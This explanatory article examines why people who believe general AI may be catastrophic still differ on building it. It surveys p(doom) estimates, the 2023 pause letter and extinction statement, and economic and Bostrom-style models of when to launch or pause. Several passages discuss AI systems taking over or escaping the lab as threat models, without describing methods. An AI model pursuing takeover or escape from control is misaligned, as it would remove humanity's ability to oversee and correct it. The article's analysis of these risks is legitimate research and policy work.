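# Believing that general AI may be catastrophic while supporting or opposing its development

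## Two separate questions: how dangerous AI is and whether to build it

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every domain. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies are working towards both. Many researchers, including leaders and staff of those companies, think the result could be a catastrophe, either human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future that is about as severe.

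People who believe general AI may be catastrophic disagree about what to do. Some want development stopped, while others build the technology, fund it or want it sooner. Some people who think the danger is imaginary also want development stopped. A person's risk belief (how likely they think AI is to cause catastrophe) is therefore separate from their stance on development (whether and how they think anyone should build it).

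Authors define the key terms differently. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defined AGI for survey respondents as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which is much closer to superintelligence than to the usual meaning of AGI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" only for harms that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, and "existential" for unrecoverable harms. The argument over whether to stop AI is mostly about unrecoverable harms, whichever word people use for them.

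### What a p(doom) figure measures

Researchers often express their belief about the risk as p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists guesses from 0% (Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist) through about 50% (the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, who have long warned of extinction).

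Some of that spread is real disagreement, and some comes from people answering different questions. Grey and Segerie point out that many experts give no time span and that "doom" has no agreed meaning. The figures below come from RTHK (2026), Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* and *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, except the last, which is from Grey and Segerie.

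| Who | Figure | Chance of what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | over 10% | AI kills all humans | the decade from 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none stated |
| Paul Christiano | 20% | most humans die | ten years from the building of powerful AI |
| Paul Christiano | 22% | AI systems take over | no fixed period |
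| Paul Christiano | 46% | humanity has irreversibly spoiled its future | ten years from the building of powerful AI |

Christiano's three numbers date from 2023 and are consistent with one another. Nine of the 20 percentage points he assigns to mass death come from causes other than a takeover, such as more destructive war or terrorism, and he thinks many bad futures leave most people alive. Anyone who quotes "Christiano's p(doom)" therefore has to choose one of the three. Published figures for Hinton also differ. Axios puts his estimate of the chance of extinction at 10–20%, while *The Economics of p(doom)* gives 50%. In 2024 Hinton said that his own impression was above 50%, but that his estimate was 10–20% once he had taken everything into account.

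The estimates also cover periods with different starting points. Hubinger's began in 2026. Christiano's ten-year period begins only once powerful AI exists, so his figures don't include a forecast of when that will be.

For the question of whether to build, the most important difference is whether the figure assumes that someone builds the AI at all. If the only danger is the AI itself, then

p(doom) = P(someone builds it) × P(catastrophe, given that someone builds it).

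Suppose Ann thinks there is a 25% chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century, and a 40% chance of catastrophe if they do. Bob is certain that somebody will build it and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. Both have a p(doom) of 10%, yet Ann thinks building it is four times as dangerous as Bob does. Ann's p(doom) may be low because she expects governments to ban the technology, so it would be a mistake to infer that she is relaxed about building it.

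Christiano's estimates also account for the precautions he expects people to take. In 2023 he put the chance that human-built AI systems take over at 15% overall, and at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it. In a September 2026 remark quoted by Axios, he said he expects a permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence without better alignment, meaning better ways of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Deriving a p(doom) from this remark also requires a guess about what people will do.

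### The parts of a stance on development

A stance on developing general AI covers whether to build it, when, how fast, who should build it, and what one should do oneself, so "for" and "against" are crude labels.

Field's survey covers the first three in a single question. Besides rating nine statements about AI and its risks, the 111 respondents picked one of four answers on when "we should build AGI": never; eventually, but not soon; soon, but not as fast as possible; or as fast as possible. The second answer is hard to classify as "for" or "against", because a person who picks it wants AGI to be built eventually but opposes projects that are trying to build it soon.

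Support for building general AI can also depend on who builds it. Someone can oppose a race between private companies but support the same research in an international project, or can want the United States to build it first and fear the same machine in the hands of an authoritarian government. What people do in their own careers is also separate from the policies they support. Hinton resigned from Google so that he could speak freely about the risks, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). Hubinger has said publicly that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence obedient, and he works on that problem at Anthropic. Their different career choices are poor evidence that one is more worried than the other.

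### Four combinations

With both questions cut down to two answers, there are four possible positions, and each has well-known holders.

Bernie Sanders, the US senator from Vermont, is worried about AI and opposes building it. According to Fortune (2026), he said in September 2026 that the people building AI admit it could threaten humanity's future, and he promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

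Amodei puts the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at one in four, but he runs one of the leading AI companies, which suggests that he supports building it.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, is unworried and for. Grey and Segerie list his p(doom) as 0%.

The fourth position, opposing general AI without fearing that it will be catastrophic, gets the least attention. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the harms of language models, holds something close to it. In 2023 she and three co-authors dismissed talk of an AI apocalypse as a distraction from harms that AI companies were already causing. In a 2024 paper with the philosopher Émile Torres, she urged researchers to stop trying to build AGI and instead work on systems with defined tasks, which engineers can test.

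Like Gebru, many people object to AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. Axios notes that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centers long before most of them had heard of p(doom). TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* complains that new data centers will take electricity and water from ordinary people. Grey and Segerie describe a fear that people will be safe and comfortable but have nothing meaningful left to do because machines do everything better. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, is angry about the companies' conduct and the ideology he suspects behind it, and he welcomes a consumer boycott.

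Each of these is a reason to oppose some AI development even at a p(doom) of zero. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball treats the extinction story as a tale that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. A reader whom Ball persuades loses only one of the reasons to want AI stopped.

### Two documents from 2023

Two public appeals, two months apart, show how a claim about risk differs from a demand about development.

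The earlier one is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be verifiable and to include every key actor, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly.

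The open letter takes a position on AI development, but a narrower one than its reputation suggests. It says it is not calling for "a pause on AI development in general", and the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) adds that products already on the market could stay there. The letter closes by looking forward to a long "AI summer" in which people enjoy the benefits. It also agrees with OpenAI on the central point, that it might be important at some point to get independent review before training new systems. They differed on timing, as the letter said that point had already come.

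The letter asks four questions about what people should allow. Two concern catastrophe: nonhuman minds that might replace us, and the loss of control of civilization. The other two are about propaganda and the automation of jobs, so someone with a p(doom) of zero could have signed in good conscience.

The second document is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023. Its single sentence says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no probability, date or request to stop anything. A government can mitigate a risk by banning the activity that causes it, and a company can believe that it mitigates the risk by doing the same activity more carefully than its rivals would. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called for guardrails, new institutions and global action in the center's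 *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, but the signatories signed only the statement.

The lists of signatories are consistent with the wording of the two documents. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the statement, but none of them signed the letter. Several co-founders of their companies also signed the statement. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement published the day the statement was released, also mentions signatories who were executives at Microsoft and Google, and notes that no Meta executives signed.

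The letter eventually drew 31,810 signatures. Among the signatories, Fortune (2023) highlighted Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Mostaque signed both documents, as did the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. This did not strictly contradict his signature, since someone can want everyone to pause and still build when others don't, but the signature was a poor predictor of what he would do next.

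The labs did not pause, and in 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand. It called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. More than 134,000 people have signed.

### I. J. Good in 1965

Long before there were AI companies, the British statistician Irving John Good both feared intelligent machines and was eager to build them. Good had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In the report *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) considered what would follow once a machine could design a better machine. He thought the outcome might be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem.

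I. J. Good's best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), opens in favor of development: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He meant a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, which is close to what people now call superintelligence. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, which could design better ones still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

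Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, observes that later writers quote the middle of this argument and tend to drop the opening sentence and the proviso. The full argument shows that Good saw the machine might escape control and wanted it soon. He looks like a neutral forecaster without the opening and like an enthusiast without the proviso. On Barrat's reading, Good held both views because he also believed that the nuclear arms race, pollution and war would overwhelm humanity unless something smarter than people came to help. The proviso is thin, because Good did not estimate how likely the machine was to be docile and left it to the machine to explain how to control it.

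In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's assistant, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", and that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. He did not call for a halt in the note, and he seems to have thought one was impossible.

### The question in September 2026

This was a puzzle for specialists for decades, but it became a public one in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and Hubinger backed him within minutes. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Axios compared the situation to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. *Anthropic insiders warn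 AI could kill all humans* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described companies going at full speed while practically begging for regulation or a global pause.

Some observers suspected that the companies' warnings were a marketing ploy. David Sacks, an investor who informally advises President Trump, has accused Anthropic of using talk of risk to win rules that would hurt smaller competitors. People who took the warnings at face value faced a different question, which *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, a Wall Street Journal explainer in Hindustan Times, puts plainly: if AI is so dangerous, why are the companies building it anyway? OpenAI and Anthropic reply that they expect to manage the risks well enough for humanity to get the benefits, and that they want the United States, rather than an authoritarian government, to control the most powerful systems. Many people in the industry add that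 superintelligence is coming whatever they do.

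## Why a belief about risk does not settle whether to build

Many people took the warnings that came out of AI companies in September 2026 as an argument for shutting the companies down. Current Affairs made that argument plainly in the title of an article that month, *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*. PC Gamer, in *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry*, had earlier asked the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement why they didn't just stop if they seriously believed it.

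Written out, the reasoning goes:

1. The people building general AI think it could wipe out humanity.
2. Therefore, general AI should not exist.

Believing that general AI may be catastrophic doesn't settle whether people ought to build it. The builders may be wrong about the danger. Even if they are right, the danger is a fact, and philosophers since David Hume have pointed out that facts alone never imply an "ought". A conclusion about whether to build also needs a premise about what matters, what the alternatives are or what people may do.

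The belief that general AI may be catastrophic rules out building it only if we add a premise like "nobody should build anything that could wipe out humanity". Most readers supply this premise without noticing, because hardly anyone disputes that extinction would be terrible. But the premise is much stronger than that, since "could" covers a chance of one in a billion as well as one in two. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith points out that some of the scientists who invented recombinant DNA thought it might wipe out humanity, as did many of those who invented nuclear technology. A ban on every technology that some of its inventors thought could kill everyone would have ruled out genetic engineering, which manufacturers now use to make insulin.

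One could argue that a belief about risk does settle whether to build once the risk passes some threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to halt work on superintelligence and argues that even a 10% chance of extinction is reason enough. People can therefore support the treaty without being confident that extinction would follow. Taylor (2026), in *If AI Could End Humanity, Why Aren’t We Acting Like It?*, has a similar fear but reaches a milder conclusion. Taylor thinks that the possible benefits don't cancel a catastrophic risk, and that a meaningful chance of catastrophe is a reason to assess the danger before going any faster. But Taylor rejects a ban on AI and asks for binding limits, independent testing before deployment and a right for governments to say no.

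### Premises that can fill the gap

The linking premises that people use, usually without stating them, mostly concern one of these matters:

- How good life would be if the AI worked as its makers hope. Somebody who expects a cure for aging will accept more danger than somebody who expects better chatbots.
- The baseline, meaning what would happen if nobody built the AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, stresses that 170,000 people already die every day, so not building is no safe option either.
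- What waiting would gain. A delay is worth a lot if researchers can use it to make the AI safer, and very little if they can't.
- How much one company or country can change the outcome. If others will build the same thing a few months later, one company's refusal may save nobody.
- What risks people may impose on others. Someone can think the gamble is a good one and still hold that no company may take it for everybody without their consent, which is one of the objections that Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes to Bostrom.

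Smith asks why anyone would build something they thought had a 25%, or even a 5%, chance of wiping out their species, and can think of two reasons. They might believe that someone else will build it if they don't, or that it will make them immortal if it doesn't kill them.

The hope of immortality concerns how good success would be. It is persuasive largely because, without radical progress in medicine, nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century. Smith thinks that a person who cared about nobody else might therefore prefer a gamble with a 25% chance of dying within a decade and a 25% chance of eternal life. Smith adds that most AI founders do care about other people and would like to make them immortal too.

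Smith believes the other reason explains more of what the companies are doing. In Smith's view, people at OpenAI and Anthropic expect Elon Musk or the Chinese Communist Party to build superintelligence if they hold back, and they would rather build it themselves and give it good values. Jacob Coxon described Anthropic similarly when resigning from the company. According to TechSpot, Coxon said people there understand the stakes but believe they must build the technology themselves, despite the risk, because nobody else will act responsibly.

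Two people can agree on Smith's 25% figure but disagree about both of these reasons, so that one goes to work at Anthropic and the other wants it closed. More evidence about how dangerous AI is might not resolve their disagreement.

### A rule for weighing the risk

Some of these premises can go into a simple rule. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if somebody builds general AI now, and count a catastrophe as worth zero. Let B be the value of the future if the AI turns out well, and W the value of the future if nobody builds it. Then build now if

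(1 − p) × B > W.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) applies the same rule to a technology with a one-time risk of killing everyone. Society should adopt it if the value of life with the technology, multiplied by the chance of surviving its introduction, is greater than the value of life without it.

Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe (p) at 20% can still disagree about whether to build. Suppose the value of not building (W) is 1. Someone who thinks success would make the future ten times as good (B = 10) gets an expected value for building of 0.8 × 10 = 8, far more than 1, and should favor it. Someone who thinks success would make the future a fifth better (B = 1.2) gets 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, slightly less than 1, and should oppose it.

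Under the rule, the highest risk worth taking is 1 − W/B, which is 90% for the first person and about 17% for the second. *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, equates this cut-off with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter".

The rule also covers people who oppose general AI for reasons other than extinction. If B is smaller than W for them, they should refuse even a perfectly safe AI. Smith compares the industry's pitch to that of a salesman whose microwave cooks perfectly, but leaves the whole family unable to work ever again and has a 2 to 25% chance of destroying the human race. A customer who would hate to live on welfare would refuse the microwave even if engineers removed the risk of extinction.

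Much of the real argument is about building later, an option not yet considered here. Suppose that waiting would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5%, but would reduce the benefit, B, by 3% because good things would arrive later and some people would miss them. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 0.97 × B, or about 0.92B, compared with 0.80B for building now.

Waiting is better than building now here whatever B is, so even the enthusiast with B = 10 should wait. For the person with B = 1.2, building later is worth about 1.11, which is more than never building (1) or building now (0.96). This person looked like an opponent of general AI but in fact favors building it later.

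This depends on how much waiting reduces the risk. If it only cut the risk from 20% to 19%, waiting would be worth 0.79B, and building now would be slightly better.

The option of waiting also helps explain why the treaty proposal's figure could reasonably be as low as 10%, even though a good superintelligence would be very valuable. If a later, safer version is worth 0.92B, building now is better only when p is below about 8%. A larger B does not change that threshold, because it makes the later version more valuable too.

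In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), another month of delay is worth taking when that month's research removes more danger from later development than people face by waiting. In its benchmark, a 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. By the rule above, building at once would be worth 0.25B and building after the pause 0.60B, before subtracting anything for the lost year. The delay would have to destroy more than half of the benefit for building at once to be the better choice. But the benchmark assumes that each month of safety research removes roughly 8% of the remaining danger. Someone who thinks safety researchers would make little progress without more advanced systems to study can accept the model's logic and still reject the pause.

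### One verdict at very different risks

Because the cut-off depends on B and W, people can hold the same position with wildly different values of p. Economists and philosophers have calculated cut-offs from assumptions about growth, lifespans and how much people value wealth:

| Source | What AI brings if it goes well | How extra wealth counts | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
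| Bostrom | remaining life expectancy rises from 40 to 1,400 years | not counted | 97% |
| Jones | 10% growth a year, lifespans double | almost log utility | 57% |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | 30% growth a year | log utility | 45% |
| Jones | 10% growth a year | almost log utility | 35% |
| Jones | 10% growth a year, lifespans double | risk aversion of 3 | 26.5% |
| Jones | 10% growth a year | risk aversion of 3 | 1.9% |
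| *The Economics of p(doom)* | 30% growth a year | risk aversion of 1.5 | 0.28% |

(The text of *The Economics of p(doom)* gives the last figure as 0.0028%, but this seems to be a slip, since the table behind it has a probability of 0.0028.)

Someone who accepts Bostrom's cut-off should favor building whether p is 1%, 20% or 90%, while someone who accepts the lowest cut-off should oppose it at all three.

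The column on wealth accounts for much of the difference. With log utility, each doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so economic growth can raise well-being without limit. With a risk aversion above 1, well-being approaches a ceiling, and people who are already comfortable gain little from becoming a thousand times richer. Jones also considers an AI that makes everyone infinitely rich overnight. With log utility, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking, a result Jones finds unappealing. With a risk aversion of 3, even infinite wealth would not justify an extinction risk above 2.6%.

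Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra money does, so in Jones's model an AI that doubled lifespans would raise the cut-off from 1.9% to 26.5% for the same cautious society. Much of the disagreement between Bostrom and more cautious writers may therefore depend on whether they expect AI to cure aging and how much they would value that.

One comment on the LessWrong post objects that Jones leaves out the real arguments against extinction and so greatly overvalues options that risk it. Jones concedes part of this. Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each individual faces the same odds in both cases. Many people feel the first is worse, and if they are right, the acceptable risks should be lower.

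The result also depends on whose values of B and W we use. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner expect that a few political leaders or chief executives will make the decision, and think these people's careers suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. A gamble that looks good with a chief executive's B and W may look terrible with the public's. And the calculation will not persuade someone who thinks that nobody may impose such a gamble on others, whatever the numbers are.

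Nobody knows p with any precision. Michael Vermeer of the research institute RAND, whom the Los Angeles Times quotes in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), says estimates of extinction risk are better understood as prophecies than forecasts, because each one rests on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. This uncertainty is a serious problem for someone whose cut-off is 17% and whose p is somewhere between 5% and 40%, but it matters much less to someone whose cut-off is 97% or 0.28%.

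### How far the two questions come apart

A belief about risk still matters, because a high p makes development hard to support. At a p of 50%, building is justified only if success would be more than twice as good as not building. At 90%, success has to be more than ten times as good, and at 99%, more than a hundred times. At 100%, no finite benefit is enough. Someone like Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks catastrophe is almost certain, would need an unusual further belief to support building superintelligence now.

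Whether to build may also depend on values. Haggstrom mentions "successionists", who would welcome AI replacing the human race and so don't value human extinction at zero. If a catastrophe has value C, the rule becomes (1 − p) × B + p × C > W. When p is 100%, this reduces to C > W, so a person certain of extinction should build only if a world run by AI would be better than one in which people carry on. Very few people think it would be. Haggstrom finds Bostrom's conclusion reckless, but is clear that Bostrom has not become a successionist and still thinks extinction is a real possibility. Bostrom favors building fairly soon because of what people alive today stand to gain.

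The other way to support building at a very high p is to believe that somebody will build it anyway. W is then the value of letting a rival go first, which may be close to zero. Suppose a careful company would cause a catastrophe with 90% probability and its reckless rival with 95%. If the company builds first, humanity's chance of survival is 10% instead of 5%, so a deeply pessimistic person could work there in good faith. But whether somebody will build it anyway depends partly on how people see the risk, because rivals who share the fear also have a reason to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models competing superpowers and finds that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest when losing control of superintelligence would harm the state more than winning the race would benefit it.

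At lower values of p, a person's belief about risk is still evidence about their stance. If B and W stay fixed, a rise in p always makes building less attractive, and near the cut-off a small rise can reverse the decision. Jones gives an example using a simpler model, in which AI raises growth to 10% a year and each year of using it carries some risk of extinction. In the United States, a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing about 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gained. With log utility, society should go on using the AI for 40 years, by which time people would be 55 times richer and the cumulative chance of extinction would be one in three. At a risk of 2% a year, the loss is 12% and society should not use the AI at all, so two people with identical values could take opposite sides because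 their risk estimates differ by one percentage point.

The people running AI companies show some sign of this effect. Smith observes that Amodei and Musk, who are more worried about extinction, have pushed harder for a pause than Sam Altman, who once put the risk at about 2%. But three executives are a small sample, and all three are still developing AI.

The effect is also weaker than the rule suggests, because p and B tend to rise together. As Jones notes, the kind of AI that could transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten human existence. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype will give both low values, while someone who expects superintelligence in a few years may give both high values, so people with a high p often expect enormous benefits too. If we learn that someone has a p(doom) of 20%, we should think it more likely that they want AI slowed down, but perhaps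 only slightly more likely.

People can believe that AI might kill everyone and still work on it without contradicting themselves. According to the Los Angeles Times, a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's stock market flotation warned that the company's work could pose "existential risks to humanity". Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* calls it "capitalist nihilism" that people like Evan Hubinger go on developing a technology they think might kill everyone. This charge of hypocrisy or worse may be fair in some cases, but two claims contradict each other only when they can't both be true, and it can be true both that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and that Hubinger works on it. To prove him inconsistent, a critic would have to show that he also accepts a premise that forbids working on something so dangerous.

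Coxon and Paul Christiano, like Hinton and Hubinger, made opposite choices despite similar fears. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon quit Anthropic because he thought AI companies were racing straight towards self-improving superintelligence. A day later, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Christiano, who warned that most people could die, was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce the risk.

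Some people who stay at AI companies may accept a premise that implies their work is wrong, but carry on because the job is interesting and pays well. Similarly, many smokers believe that smoking is likely to kill them and that they ought to quit. We can blame them for not acting on their beliefs, but their smoking isn't evidence that cigarettes are safe.

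## Building for the sake of people alive today

The 97% cut-off in the last section comes from a 2026 working paper by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* taught many readers to fear the technology. In the paper, Bostrom argues that people alive today can expect to live longer if somebody builds superintelligence fairly soon, even if there is a large chance that it kills them all.

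The argument takes a person-affecting view, in which outcomes matter only through their effect on people who already exist. Bostrom leaves future generations for another paper, along with what he calls "arcane" matters, such as aliens and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom rejects the comparison, sometimes made by opponents of superintelligence, between building it and playing Russian roulette. In Russian roulette, a healthy person risks death for nothing, whereas Bostrom argues that we will all die anyway if superintelligence isn't built. In reply to the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

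Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without a bypass operation, the patient will probably live for some months, with a small but cumulative daily risk of death. The operation could kill the patient, but if it works, it brings many more years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on how much risk the patient will accept, how much they care about distant years, how good life would be afterwards, and whether a better surgeon is likely to become available. Each of these factors has a counterpart in Bostrom's models.

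The comparison assumes that there is no other cure and that the patient makes the decision. Critics have attacked both assumptions.

### Where the 97% comes from

In Bostrom's simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left (roughly the world's life expectancy at birth, 73, minus its median age, a little over 30). He assumes that medicine developed with superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live about 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

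Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At a 90% risk, for example, people could expect 0.1 × 1,400 = 140 years, which is still more than three times what they have now.

The general condition is

x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0).

Here m0 is a person's annual risk of death before AGI (1/40, or 2.5%) and m1 is the annual risk after a successful launch (1/1,400). The quality of a year of life is q0 before AGI and q1 afterwards. Life expectancy is one divided by the annual risk of death, so this is the rule from the last section with W = q0/m0 and B = q1/m1. If life after AGI were twice as good as life now, the threshold would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%.

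The highest acceptable risk is much lower if superintelligence doesn't cure aging. Suppose it adds only 20 years, so that people can expect to live 60 more years instead of 40. Then the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. It rises to 67% if all 60 years are also twice as good.

The x in these formulas covers only extinction. Bostrom notes that the acceptable chance of a misaligned superintelligence could be even higher, since such an AI might not kill everybody. But the formulas leave out the permanent loss of human control over the future, which is some people's main fear. Death is also the worst possible outcome in the model, so anyone who fears that AI could trap people in something worse should use a lower threshold.

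### When waiting is worth it

Bostrom's second model lets people wait while safety researchers make AGI less dangerous. If launching today carries a risk of p0, launching after t years carries a risk of p0 × e^(−rt), where r is the rate at which research removes the danger. It follows from his formulas that people should keep waiting as long as

r × p > m0 × (1 − p) − m1,

where p is the risk at that moment. The left side is the risk that another year of research would remove. The right side is approximately the chance that a person dies during that year although a launch today would have saved them.

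Suppose that the risk is 20% and that research removes a tenth of it every year. Another year of research then lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and a launch would have had an 80% chance of saving them, so these deaths lower the average person's chance of being saved by about 2 points. The best delay is only eight months. If the risk is 50%, a year of research lowers it by about 5 points, while deaths during the year lower the average chance of being saved by little more than 1. The best delay is then 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19%.

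Slow research doesn't always justify a long wait. At a 50% risk, the best delay is zero if researchers make no progress at all, 9.4 years if they remove 10% of the danger a year, 3.9 years at 50% a year and about one year at 99%. Waiting is pointless in the first case, and in the last the job is soon done. (For a 95% risk and progress of 1% a year, the table in Bostrom's paper gives a delay of 14.3 years, but this seems to be a slip, since the formula gives about 31.)

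Bostrom then adds three complications, one on top of another. The delays below are from the paper and assume that research removes 10% of the danger each year. The first threshold is also from the paper, but the others follow from its formulas.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk if the choice is now or never | Best delay at a 20% risk | Best delay at a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
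| People discount future years by 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Also, life after AGI is twice as good | 72% | none | 6.7 years |
| Also, extra years have diminishing value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting makes the biggest difference to the threshold. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year now. Most of the 1,400 years are much further off than that, so together they are worth less than twice a normal remaining lifespan, down from 35 times. At this rate, which Bostrom treats as medium, someone who expects a longer life but not a better one should turn down a 50% gamble that is clearly worth taking under the simplest model.

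The prospect of a better life after AGI is a reason to launch sooner. But even if that life were infinitely good, people with the same discount rate and the same rate of safety progress should wait whenever the risk is above about 34%, because waiting improves their chance of reaching it. If life after AGI would be much better than life now, discounting the future becomes a reason to hurry, because impatient people want the good years to start sooner.

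The last row accounts for people valuing the next ten years of life more than ten years far into an already long life. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Bostrom takes the strength of this effect from health economics studies, and including it makes the model's results a little more cautious.

### Getting to AGI fast, then pausing

Nobody can launch AGI today, so a further model divides the wait into two phases. In Phase 1, AGI doesn't exist, and safety researchers can study only weaker systems. In Phase 2, it exists but its makers have not deployed it widely. Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress at the start of Phase 2, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help with their work. He assumes they reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5 or 10% a year for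 the following five years, and 2% a year after that.

At these rates, the first 1.3 years of Phase 2 remove nearly half of the remaining danger and further waiting gains much less, which is why the best pause is often 1.3 years. If AGI is five years away and research removes 5% of the danger each year until then, the best pause is about nine months for an initial risk of 20%, 1.3 years for 50% and five years for 95%.

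The best plan changes again if people can also make AGI arrive sooner. In the same scenario, with an initial risk of 20% or 50%, the best plan is to get AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which means launching 3.7 years earlier than the default. At 80%, the best plan is to launch about two years later than the default. Bostrom sums up the general advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

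The advice to hurry depends on the guess that a year spent studying real AGI removes several times as much danger as a year spent preparing for it. That guess is plausible, but the rates are only illustrative. The model also assumes that AI can cause extinction only at launch, so an AGI still in the laboratory can't escape and kill everyone. If it could, rushing to build one and then studying it for a year would look much less attractive.

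The pause would also have to come when the pressure to deploy is strongest. Clark (2026), an Anthropic employee, suggests in his newsletter *Import AI 445* that critics might compare the plan to catching a falling knife. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead over competitors to work on safety, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, less than the 1.3-year pause that often comes out best in his model.

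Longer pauses would require government involvement, and Bostrom lists many ways such pauses could go wrong. Work could move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military projects. A pause that came too early could discredit later ones, and a temporary moratorium could become permanent. He also thinks near-AGI systems could make the world more dangerous during a pause, for example by helping someone make biological weapons. That risk would favor a shorter pause.

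Another version of the model includes safety tests. In this version, the new AGI's risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. Researchers test the system each time they cut its risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk fails 30% of the time. The best plan is then to launch sooner after passes and later after failures, instead of fixing a date in advance.

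Tests can delay or hasten the launch. In one scenario, they lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, they shorten the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because systems that keep passing are launched earlier. These figures depend on the people in charge actually delaying the launch after a failed test.

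### The old, the sick and the poor

An average remaining life expectancy of 40 years hides a conflict between younger and older people. With a 3% discount rate and no change in quality of life, the now-or-never threshold is about 34% for someone with 60 years left and about 76% for someone with 10. At a risk of 50%, the older person should want to launch and the younger one should refuse.

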